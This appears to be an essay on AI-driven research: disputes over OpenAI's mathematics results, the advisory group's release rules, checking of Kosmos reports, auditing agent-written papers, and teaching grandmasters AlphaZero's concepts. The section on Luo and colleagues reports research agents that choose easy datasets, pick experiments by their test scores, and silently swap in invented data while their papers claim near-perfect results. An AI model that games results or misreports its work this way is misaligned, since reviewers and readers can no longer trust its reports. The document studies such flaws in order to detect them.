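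The next dispute followed OpenAI's announcement on 8 September that thousands of AI agents, working in parallel for 88 hours, had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company, had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after word of his research had spread, and of copying an unusual approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that Buckmaster also said OpenAI had pressed him not to credit Alpöge.

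Outsiders have no good way to decide between these accounts. They would need to know when OpenAI's staff chose the problem, what they had heard, and what they told the agents to try.

### The Fields medallists' letter

Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026) explained there that the letter came out of a week of discussion among the medallists, and that they skipped the kind of consultation behind the Leiden Declaration because the matter was urgent.

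The medallists accept that AI models can now solve major open problems in many fields, a notable change from June, when Alper and colleagues warned governments not to "believe the hype". The medallists object to companies using those problems as benchmarks. They argue that a famous problem is valuable as a landmark because, until now, anyone who solved one had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying that idea until it could go into a textbook. A company that wants only the solution can skip that work, and the result no longer shows that anyone has learned anything.

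The rest of the letter is about people. Supervisors often give students a problem because working on it will teach them something, and the problem no longer serves that purpose if a model solves it first. Hurried announcements leave no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. Ideas from a model will become part of mathematics only if people volunteer to develop them and pass them on. The medallists do not reject AI, which they think could speed up real understanding. They make no specific demands, but say the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology.

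According to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the letter had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, well above the total the Leiden Declaration reached in almost six months. A protest is easier to sign than a list of duties, and the letter also followed a news story that was widely discussed in the field.

### The advisory group's recommendations

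On 21 September OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had resolved more than 100 other open problems. It also introduced a group of mathematicians, AGMAI, who would advise on how to release such results. OpenAI had first approached some of them about an external advisory board. They set up an independent group instead, with OpenAI's agreement, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

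The nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, and Ulrike Tillmann, a vice president of the International Mathematical Union. They are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have accepted no restrictions on their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* adds that the group will not advise on the pace of OpenAI's internal progress, although pace was one of the medallists' main concerns.

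The group asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies and published its advice on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Since companies are doing so anyway, the group goes on to explain how they should release the results. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the old rules are enough: she posts a preprint, submits it to a journal and gives talks. The other recommendations are mainly for papers that nobody understands yet. OpenAI said it had followed the group's guidelines in October, but it followed some much more closely than others:

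| What the group recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Not met. OpenAI plans to continue |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Met, about two weeks after OpenAI announced that it had them |
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas | Partly met. One mathematician saw an improvement, and OpenAI promised better citations in future |
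| Write up each proof like an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction | Met unevenly. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data, and some experts struggled with them |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Mostly not met. OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, though it set rules for revisions and citations |
| Avoid using results as marketing | Debatable. The announcement was short, but it still advertised an unreleased model |
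| Name the model, and give the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Mostly not met. The model has no public name, and OpenAI gave only ten summaries of reasoning and an average for computing. Engadget reported that it released no prompts, though Leech and colleagues found prompts for those ten results |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state which lack a formal version | Partly met. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and OpenAI said it would add more |
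| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Partly met. OpenAI said it had tried about 4,000 but did not list the failures |
| Pay for work on human understanding, and let existing non-profit institutions decide how to spend the money | Promised in part. OpenAI named no sum and no organiser |

The group also said that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to the models than by solving problems themselves, according to a summary by Capucci (2026), who liked the advice. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the group warned of a two-tier system in which companies get ahead of everyone else. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI argues that testing models on mathematics could eventually give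 researchers new tools. For now, though, only OpenAI can use the model behind the October results.

### Mathematicians who see it differently

Some mathematicians were impressed. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said a human author of one October proof would have won an instant Fields Medal. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London had already spent a day with a publicly available model on routine work that would once have taken him weeks. He wrote on X that he felt more like a conductor than a whole orchestra. His experience supports the group's point about access, since he could choose the questions himself and check the answers in a field he knew.

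Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, challenges the medallists. He agrees with Thurston that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof. The classification of finite simple groups, a kind of complete catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, has a proof thousands of pages long that no one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, and he sees nothing necessarily wrong with that.

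Nguyen is right that understanding can belong to a group. But the people who worked on the classification understood their own parts of it and could explain them to one another. When a group receives an AI proof, no member yet understands any part of it, and someone has to pay them to study it. So the advisory group's request for funding is compatible with Nguyen's view, and perhaps follows from it.

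Gowers broadly supports the Leiden Declaration but has not signed it. He did not sign the medallists' letter either, though he joined the advisory group. In 2000 he predicted a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of mathematics, and added that it probably wouldn't last long. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that on two occasions a model has since solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He was glad to have the solutions but did not enjoy the experience. He mainly fears that fewer people will spend years becoming experts, so that within a decade or two there could be an enormous literature that no human community really understands.

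Kirwin Hampshire, another mathematician, finds the declaration too comforting. He calls it "a well-muffled scream", because being allowed to explain and admire a machine's proofs would not make up for losing the chance to discover something. Rules about publishing results cannot address that objection. Tao has a more practical worry about the same loss. According to Bumiller in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, Tao says the rush is hurting young mathematicians, who may lose years of work.

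### What norms without enforcement can change

Mathematicians can enforce norms on one another. If one takes credit for a colleague's idea, a journal can reject her paper and a university can decline to promote her. These penalties don't work on OpenAI because it doesn't need publications or academic jobs. Alper and colleagues concede that mathematicians have no comparable role in corporate decisions, and they ask only that collaborations with industry meet the standards academics expect of each other.

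Even so, criticism has had some effect. OpenAI corrected its August publicity within days and published the full texts of results that it had at first only announced. It also said that the critics had shown why AI companies need to engage thoughtfully with mathematicians. We cannot know how much of this OpenAI would have done anyway. It documented its later results less fully than the August ones, which came out before the advisory group existed.

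OpenAI generally accepted advice that left it in control. It published papers, set rules for correcting them and promised money, but it did not identify the model, hand the papers to an independent repository or stop testing. It may have had commercial reasons, since competitors could use a full set of prompts and computing costs.

Consulting mathematicians can also help a company's reputation whether or not it takes their advice. Hairer wrote that it would be naive to expect AI companies not to bend the group's words to suit their publicity. Publishing specific terms under its own name, as the group did, is probably the best protection. Anyone can compare a company's actions with those terms, which apply equally to Anthropic, Google and any other company that produces significant mathematics.

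Other institutions could add some pressure. Funders could refuse to support collaborations that ignore the declaration, as Alper and colleagues suggest, though that would bind academics more than companies. Governments could regulate the industry or fund alternatives to it. In October Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences published a report that listed independent verification and access to AI among its priorities, according to Tao (2026) in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*.

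Mathematicians can also refuse to help OpenAI, which relies on them to judge, correct and explain its results. Two days after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics, a group with a reported 752 members, urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. If leading experts joined this boycott, OpenAI would find it much harder to persuade anyone that its results matter. But the manuscripts are already public, and if the experts also refused to read them, nobody would understand them.

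## Kosmos and the checking of machine-written research reports

A mathematician who doubts a machine's theorem can ask for a Lean proof, but biologists have no equivalent, because deciding whether measurements support a claim about ageing neurons takes judgement as well as logic. Someone has to look at the data, the analysis and the earlier literature. Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company, tried to make this checking easier with Kosmos, a research agent it introduced in November 2025. Every statement in a Kosmos report links to the code or paper behind it.

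### How Kosmos works

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, such as explaining why neurons in one part of the brain are especially vulnerable to ageing. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system then runs for up to 12 hours, during which the scientist cannot intervene.

Kosmos works in cycles. In each cycle, it assigns up to ten tasks to separate agents, which work in parallel. Some agents search for and read papers, while others write and run code to analyse the dataset. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to a shared store of findings, which its developers call a world model, and uses the store to choose the next cycle's tasks.

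In the run on ageing, an early analysis of mouse neurons identified the gene *Atp10a*. A literature search linked it to the survival of certain neurons and to brain disease. Further analyses showed that this gene and nine related ones became less active with age. These genes help keep one kind of fat molecule off the outer surface of the cell, so Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons expose the molecule, which prompts immune cells to eat the neurons. The researchers later found a weaker version of the same pattern in another group's data.

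An average Kosmos run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature searches, in which the agents write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports. For each statement, it cites either a paper or a Jupyter notebook, a file that contains code and its output. A reader who doubts a number can open the notebook and rerun the code.

### How often the statements were right

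Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to grade them. The graders did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They did their own analysis or searched the literature themselves, then marked each statement as supported or refuted. They judged 79.4% of the statements to be accurate, but the rate varied by type:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count implied by the percentage |
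|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

With only nineteen interpretations, the usual statistical formula gives a plausible range of 36% to 77% for the true rate. But the low measured rate fits what the graders told the developers, that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims. The developers think it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically important ones.

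In one example from the Kosmos paper, Kosmos and a human team separately searched genetic data for proteins that affect scarring of the heart muscle, and 31 of the 32 proteins they found were the same. Kosmos then suggested that a genetic variant might act on the leading protein by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule binds. The standard databases list no predicted binding site at that position. A reader could rerun the analysis successfully and still miss this unless she knew which database to consult.

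The error rate matters more when a conclusion depends on several statements. If it depends on five, and each has a 79.4% chance of being right regardless of the others, the chance that all five are right is 0.794⁵, or about 32%. The chance is 46% if all five are data-analysis statements, and about 30% if three are data-analysis statements, one is from the literature and one is an interpretation.

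In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. If an agent misreads a column of data, every statement based on that column may be wrong, while the statements in another run are all correct. Clustering like this would raise the chance of all five statements being right, to at most 79%. The 32% figure is therefore probably pessimistic, though nobody has published how Kosmos's errors cluster.

A reader also has to find the errors. Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims, of which about five would be wrong at the average error rate. Those claims come from eight or nine of the agents' tasks, so a full set of three or four discoveries draws on 24 to 36 tasks. If each task took two hours to check (an assumption), checking them all would take 48 to 72 hours, or between one and two working weeks. That is longer than the 12-hour run, but much less than the six months that collaborating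 scientists thought the research would have taken them.

The links should make checking quicker, but the grading exercise did not test this because the graders worked without them. Mitchener and colleagues concede that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and significant.

An outside test found problems that the links would not have exposed. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation and cancer by checking whether the genes Kosmos picked were better predictors than genes picked at random. One gene, *CDO1*, clearly was, since only about 1 in 250 random genes did as well. A set of 12 genes for predicting the return of prostate cancer gave a mixed result. The third hypothesis, about genes that respond to DNA damage, failed because the data covered only four cell types and three quarters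 of random gene sets showed a correlation at least as strong.

Three hypotheses are too few to give a success rate, and Nusrat and Nusrat used the same datasets as Kosmos. But their method shows that a checker has to come up with tests. Anyone who reran the notebooks would have seen what Kosmos did, but would still have had to think of the comparison with random genes.

### What later systems have achieved

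Edison Scientific has since rebuilt Kosmos. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2025 design "legacy" and describes a single agent that writes code, discusses the approach with scientists and responds to feedback while it works, which removes one of the old system's main limitations. On request, it will build a website that sets out its reasoning and results. Several drug companies now use it, and Edison points to a paper in *Nature* that followed one project from a disease to a new treatment. White and colleagues give no new accuracy figure. Companies can run Kosmos on their own confidential data, which outsiders cannot check.

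The best recent measurements come from a test that the company introduced in August. According to *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026), most earlier tests used analyses that would take a person about an hour, whereas this one uses whole studies. Each of its 20 tasks is based on a published paper in computational biology. The agent receives the raw data, the research question and a general plan, and has to produce the tables and other files behind the paper's findings. A program compares these 138 files with the originals.

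Edison Scientific reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best of 13 leading models, with an average score of 0.48, and that the worst scored 0.00. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. The company had extended the comparison to 20 models by 16 October, according to its *Benchmarks*.

These scores are not comparable with Kosmos's 79%. An agent loses marks on BixBench3 if it fails to finish an analysis, while the Kosmos graders saw only statements that appeared in a report. An agent's result may also differ from the published file because the agent made a different but reasonable choice. Because the scientist supplies the question and the plan, the test mostly doesn't cover interpretation, where Kosmos did worst.

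### Flaws that a finished paper can hide

Some mistakes do not appear in any single statement, because they lie in the selection of what to test or report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four flaws of this kind in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up as a paper. Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the underlying models could not have seen it in training. The systems had to work out a hidden rule for sorting strings of coloured shapes.

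The researchers first tested whether the systems chose easy tests for their own methods. Each system had to pick four datasets from a list of 20 that ranged from easy to extremely hard. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, whatever they were, in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18% of the time, but the share rose to 47% when it could see how well earlier methods had scored on each dataset.

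The second flaw was data leakage, in which a system learns from data that should be kept for the final test. Luo and colleagues gave some of the test data wrong labels, so a method that had not used those data beforehand could score no more than about 70% or 80%. Neither system used the test data early. However, several runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or 100%, and the logs showed that it had sometimes replaced the full dataset with a smaller or invented one. The finished papers did not always mention this.

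The third was misuse of metrics. Given two equally good metrics, neither system seemed to favour the more flattering one. But the order of the metrics in the instructions strongly affected what Agent Laboratory reported. When one particular metric came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs.

The last flaw was selection after the fact, which means trying many experiments and reporting whichever did best on the final test. Luo and colleagues swapped the test scores of five experiments so that the one with the worst development result had the best test score. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 49% of trials, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it in 10%, up from 1%.

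Luo and colleagues then measured how easily a reviewer could detect the flaws. They collected 200 projects for each flaw, half of which contained it, and planted the flaw by hand where it was rare. The reviewer was a language model with instructions on what to look for. It judged each project twice, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well:

| Flaw | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
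|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the reviewer did little better than a coin toss, catching 47% of the flaws and wrongly flagging 44% of the sound projects. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

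That false alarm rate would be a serious problem for a journal. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submitted papers contain a flaw. The reviewer would flag about 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 papers without a flaw. Someone would have to check all 348 flagged papers, and more than three quarters of them would be false alarms.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper by an AI system. Their experiment supports this, since the evidence was in the logs and missing from the papers. But a language model can read a long log in seconds, and the experiment does not show that a human referee with one afternoon would do better with the logs than without them.

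### Proposals for recording agent research

Researchers made several proposals in 2026 to make logs more useful. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) starts, as Heidari and Mohseni do, from the premise that scientists can question one another and hold each other to account. An AI agent has no reputation to lose, and its explanation of what it did may be wrong. Mo therefore wants a record that does not depend on the agent's account.

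Research software would automatically log every prompt, output and decision, along with the model's version and settings. It would also tag each action with its purpose and the phase of research. For example, a tag could distinguish an analysis that tested a prediction from one that searched the data for anything interesting, which gives weaker evidence. The software would link each conclusion to the results and data behind it. If someone corrected a dataset, the software would flag everything that depended on it.

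Mo accepts that people could not review all of this. Programs would run simple checks on everything, people would inspect random samples and flagged items, and only high-stakes claims would get a full human review. Mo also admits the logs would cost money to store, might expose private data and could put poorer research groups at a disadvantage. Scientists might explore less freely if the software recorded every false start.

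*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the paper as the main product of research with an "agent-native research artifact", a package of claims, code, evidence and project history, including failed experiments. Software could generate an ordinary paper from the package on request. He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, compare such a record to a laboratory notebook whose entries link directly to the data and code. A sceptic can use the failed experiments to count how many attempts came before the success. But the package is "designed not to be read, but to be operated" by another AI agent.

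Records also have to survive changes, because a paper may exist as a preprint, a published version and a corrected version, each with different people's notes attached. *A Stateful Research Information Infrastructure for Scientific Discovery* (Kong and Wu, 2026) describes Gewu Insight, a program that gives each paper one permanent key and attaches all its versions and notes to that key. "Stateful" means that the record keeps its history, so a new version does not erase the old one or its notes. The program passed all 160 of its developers' tests for telling papers and files apart and all 104 for preserving records through changes. Kong and Wu leave links to individual claims for future work.

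In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), Yin, Du and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States propose storing each claim as a separate record that points to the exact value it relies on. Suppose an agent writes that a new method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment showed a smaller gain. An ordinary log might contain both numbers hundreds of entries apart. With the separate record, a checking program could compare the two and mark the claim as unsupported. Kosmos's links lead only to the notebook, so a reader still has to find the right number inside it.

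### One claim, written out

In the invented record below, an AI agent has analysed a greenhouse trial in which 40 tomato plants grew under white lamps and 40 under lamps with extra blue light. Most of the fields come from the claim entries that *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes. The exact values and the verification result follow Yin and colleagues, and the tag for phase and intention follows Mo.

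| Field | As a machine reads it | As a person reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `claim-017; version: 2` | This is the project's seventeenth claim, and the agent has revised it once |
| Statement | `effect(blue_light, fruit_kg) = +12%` | Extra blue light made the plants produce 12% more fruit |
| Conditions | `variety: A; plants: 40+40; days: 90; site: greenhouse-1` | The trial covered one variety in one greenhouse for 90 days |
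| Phase and intention | `analysis; test(hypothesis-004)` | The agent was testing an idea it had already written down |
| Proof | `run-052; compare.py; commit: 41ab` | These links open the analysis and the version of the code it used |
| Evidence basis | `harvest.csv; rows: 1-80; column: fruit_kg` | The weights come from the harvest records of all 80 plants |
| Values used | `white: 2.50; blue: 2.80` | Plants averaged 2.50 kg of fruit under white lamps and 2.80 kg under the others |
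| Falsification criteria | `ci95_lower <= 0` | The claim fails if the data are compatible with no increase |
| Dependencies | `claim-009` | The claim assumes that the lamps were the only difference between the groups |
| Verification | `numeric_check: supported; human_review: none` | A program has confirmed the arithmetic, but no person has reviewed the claim |
| Status | `provisional` | The claim is waiting for review |

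The arithmetic is right, since 2.80 is 12% more than 2.50. A reader who follows the link to claim 9 might find that the agent based it on a planting list that includes lamps but no temperatures. If she works in the greenhouse, she may remember that the blue lamps hung over the warmest benches, so the extra fruit could be due to the heat. Once she rejects claim 9, the software can flag claim 17 and everything else that depends on claim 9.

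The record helped her find the weak assumption quickly, but she recognised it as weak because she knew the greenhouse. She also relied on the right-hand column, which an AI model would probably write in a real system. If the model had left out the line about the lamps, she might never have opened claim 9.

### Whether people could use such records

A complete record may be as hard to read as the research itself. The code from one average Kosmos run would fill 840 pages at 50 lines a page, and a reader would also have the 1,500 papers to get through. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) supports agent-native records but warns that experts may be unable to read such long logs, and that relying mainly on them could hinder human oversight.

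Advocates of claim records reply that nobody needs to read the whole log. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, agree that an ordinary log shows everything but makes very little of it easy to check. Their program turns the log into a graph, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and follow links labelled "supports", "produces" or "checked by" back to a particular table, file or test. To check the greenhouse claim, a reviewer would open a handful of items out of perhaps hundreds.

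This is a good answer as long as the graph is right. In *LEDGER*, ordinary software copies the raw log, but an AI agent decides which entries belong together and which evidence supports which claim. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this part is an interpretation, and they let reviewers inspect how the agent made it. A reviewer can easily catch a wrong link by following it, but it is much harder to notice that the agent left out a failed experiment, because she would have to search the log for it.

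The log may also be wrong or incomplete. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of the steps in an analysis does not guarantee that those steps are the ones that ran. Someone independent has to rerun the analysis to confirm the record, and rerunning it gets harder as software ages. In *From Papers to Progress*, Cusati and Brown (2026) cite an effort to revive 131 published research tools. After thousands of hours, only 76 of them worked.

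Even an accurate record does more to help people challenge a claim than to help them understand it. A critic can use the record to find the evidence and say exactly what is wrong with it. But someone could trace every statement about *Atp10a* to its source and still not understand why neurons in that part of the brain are the vulnerable ones.

Nobody seems to have measured whether these records save people time. Yin and colleagues offer a worked example, and Kim and colleagues present two case studies. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) comes closest, describing a system called VeriLA as reducing human effort. But VeriLA has a model grade an agent's output against human standards, so any effort saved comes from handing part of the judgement to the model.

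A direct test would not be hard to set up, because Luo and colleagues already have hundreds of projects with known flaws. Researchers could have human referees review these projects, giving some referees the paper alone, some the raw logs and some a claim graph. They could then record how long each referee took and how many flaws each one found.

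## Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

A sceptic can read the code behind a Kosmos report, but can't look up what a trained neural network has learned, because the network contains only numbers. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, probably learned things about chess that people don't know. It trained by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, and became stronger than any person. Programs like it were the starting point for Carter's legibility problem. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find the ideas behind some of AlphaZero's moves and teach them to grandmasters.

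In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had reported that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the program's internal activity. AlphaZero had arrived at these concepts by itself, which gave some reason to hope that people might be able to learn some of its unfamiliar ones.

### Finding the concepts

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses those estimates to explore how the game might continue. As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. One of the layers Schut and colleagues studied produces 16,384 numbers.

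Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers, represented by a weight for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results shows how strongly the concept is present.

To find the weights without knowing the concept in advance, they compared two lines of play from the same position. AlphaZero had chosen one line, and its search had rated the other as worse. They looked for weights that gave the chosen line a higher total at every step. Suppose that the list had only three numbers, and that at one step they were 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 1 and 4 in the other. A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the rest gives totals of 5 and 1, which tells the lines apart. Many other weights would also work, so the method favours solutions in which most weights are zero. (Some plans work by preventing something, and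 for those the researchers looked for a lower total in the chosen line.)

The researchers wanted advanced ideas, so they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on Elo, the standard chess rating system, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker.

This produced a large number of candidate concepts, many of them familiar or useful in only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another program could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

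The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each set of weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently reconstructed it better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. At these rates, 24 of every 1,000 candidates would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty filter.

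The novelty filter is rough because it compares a concept with grandmasters' games, which may leave out ideas that the players know but seldom get to use.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, and all had held a world championship title. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The paper does not identify which score belongs to which grandmaster.

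Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody named or described the concepts at any stage.

| Player | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
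|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, apparently because it counts 16 puzzles after teaching instead of 15.)

All four players improved, but of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If teaching had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18.

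Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error, or margin of uncertainty, of only 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with their own counts. They recorded eight rises, three ties and two falls, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The usual formula then gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still larger than chance would normally produce, but by much less than the paper suggests.

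Even if the gain is real, the players may not have learned the particular concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster knows that the answer is often a move that looks wrong and can use that to rule out the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it less likely with players who routinely look for surprising moves. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random and each player saw only a few.

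The study would have been stronger with a control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the same final test. Schut and colleagues made this comparison with the student program, but it would be harder with grandmasters because there are few of them and each puzzle takes a long time. They also gave each player a different set to cover more concepts, so players can't be compared on the same one. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that experts can learn from a machine's examples, but it doesn't show how much they learned or whether they went on to win more games.

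In one puzzle, the grandmaster put White's bishop on its natural square straight away. AlphaZero first moves it to a different square, which provokes Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the natural one. The bishop ends up in the same place, but the pawn's advance has left a weakness near Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a poor trade by the usual count of nine points for six. After the trade, White stands better if the pawn has moved but has a losing position otherwise.

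Another puzzle for the same concept features a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster could explain the purpose of the queen move, and went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two. But Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what this puzzle and the previous one have in common, and they can only describe the concept loosely. A player may therefore have acquired a skill that nobody can put into words. The skill is useful in games, but a teacher would have to pass it on through examples, as AlphaZero did.

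### Why chess is an easy case

The rules of chess are fixed, and AlphaZero learned by playing the game itself. A scientific model usually learns from measurements, so a pattern in it may come from the thing being studied, from faulty instruments, or from the choices of the people who collected the data.

Chess programs are also easy to evaluate. They have beaten the best human players for decades, so Schut and colleagues could reasonably treat AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers. In biology, a model can be accurate on average but wrong about the case a researcher cares about, so the correct answers would have to come from experiments, and checking the answer to one puzzle might take months.

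The pupils were also unusually well prepared. They rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and chess players routinely learn from puzzles. They can see the threats in a position by looking at it, but no biologist can read several hundred letters of protein sequence that way. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the inputs and outputs of biological models are not readable in themselves.

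For the method to work in science, a model would need to have learned something true that experts don't know, and researchers would need an independent way to check it and examples that an expert can read. The novelty filter would also be harder to build than in chess, because grandmasters' games are already in the form that AlphaZero takes as input, while much of what biologists know is in prose.

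### Sparse autoencoders in biology

Researchers who look for concepts inside biological models mostly use a tool called a sparse autoencoder. A network packs many concepts into the same numbers, so a single number may reflect several unrelated things. To address this, the autoencoder, a second, smaller network, rewrites the list of numbers as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. It must then reconstruct the original list from the few nonzero entries.

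In the standard form that *PairSAE* (2026) gives, with the symbols slightly simplified, the two steps are:

*h* = σ(*Ex* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Dh* + *c*

*x* is the original list, *h* is the longer one and *x̂* is the reconstruction. σ is usually a function that turns negative values into zeros. Training adjusts the tables of weights *E* and *D*, and the constants *b* and *c*, until *x̂* is close to *x* and most entries of *h* are zero. Each entry of *h* is called a feature. Researchers collect the inputs for which a feature is nonzero and try to work out what those inputs have in common.

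The method finds many features in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an earlier project, InterPLM, that found thousands of features for things such as binding sites and recurring structural patterns. In January 2026 another team published 16,384 features from a newer model, ESMC, and used GPT-5 to describe each one. Of these, 2,984 concern where a protein binds other molecules, and 1,189 concern the reactions it speeds up.

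Biologists already had these categories. The match is good evidence that the model has learned real biology, but biologists learn little about proteins from it. The usual way of naming features makes this outcome likely. *ProtSAE* (2025) explains that researchers typically train the autoencoder first and then compare its features with existing annotations. A feature that represented something unknown would probably get no label, or the label of the nearest familiar thing. Schut and colleagues instead discarded the familiar concepts.

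The study of Boltz-1, an open-source program that predicts protein structures as AlphaFold does, tests the labels that a language model proposes for the program's features. The researchers turn a label into a prediction that could fail. To take an invented example, a feature labelled "binds zinc" should switch on for zinc-binding proteins that the language model has not seen. If it does, the label fits the feature, but biologists would still need an experiment to learn anything new about zinc.

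Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a model that can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire expected the model to rely on chemical marks on the DNA, which earlier research had linked to the disease. But a sparse autoencoder showed that nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and that all nine closely tracked fragment length. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but nobody had studied it systematically in Alzheimer's.

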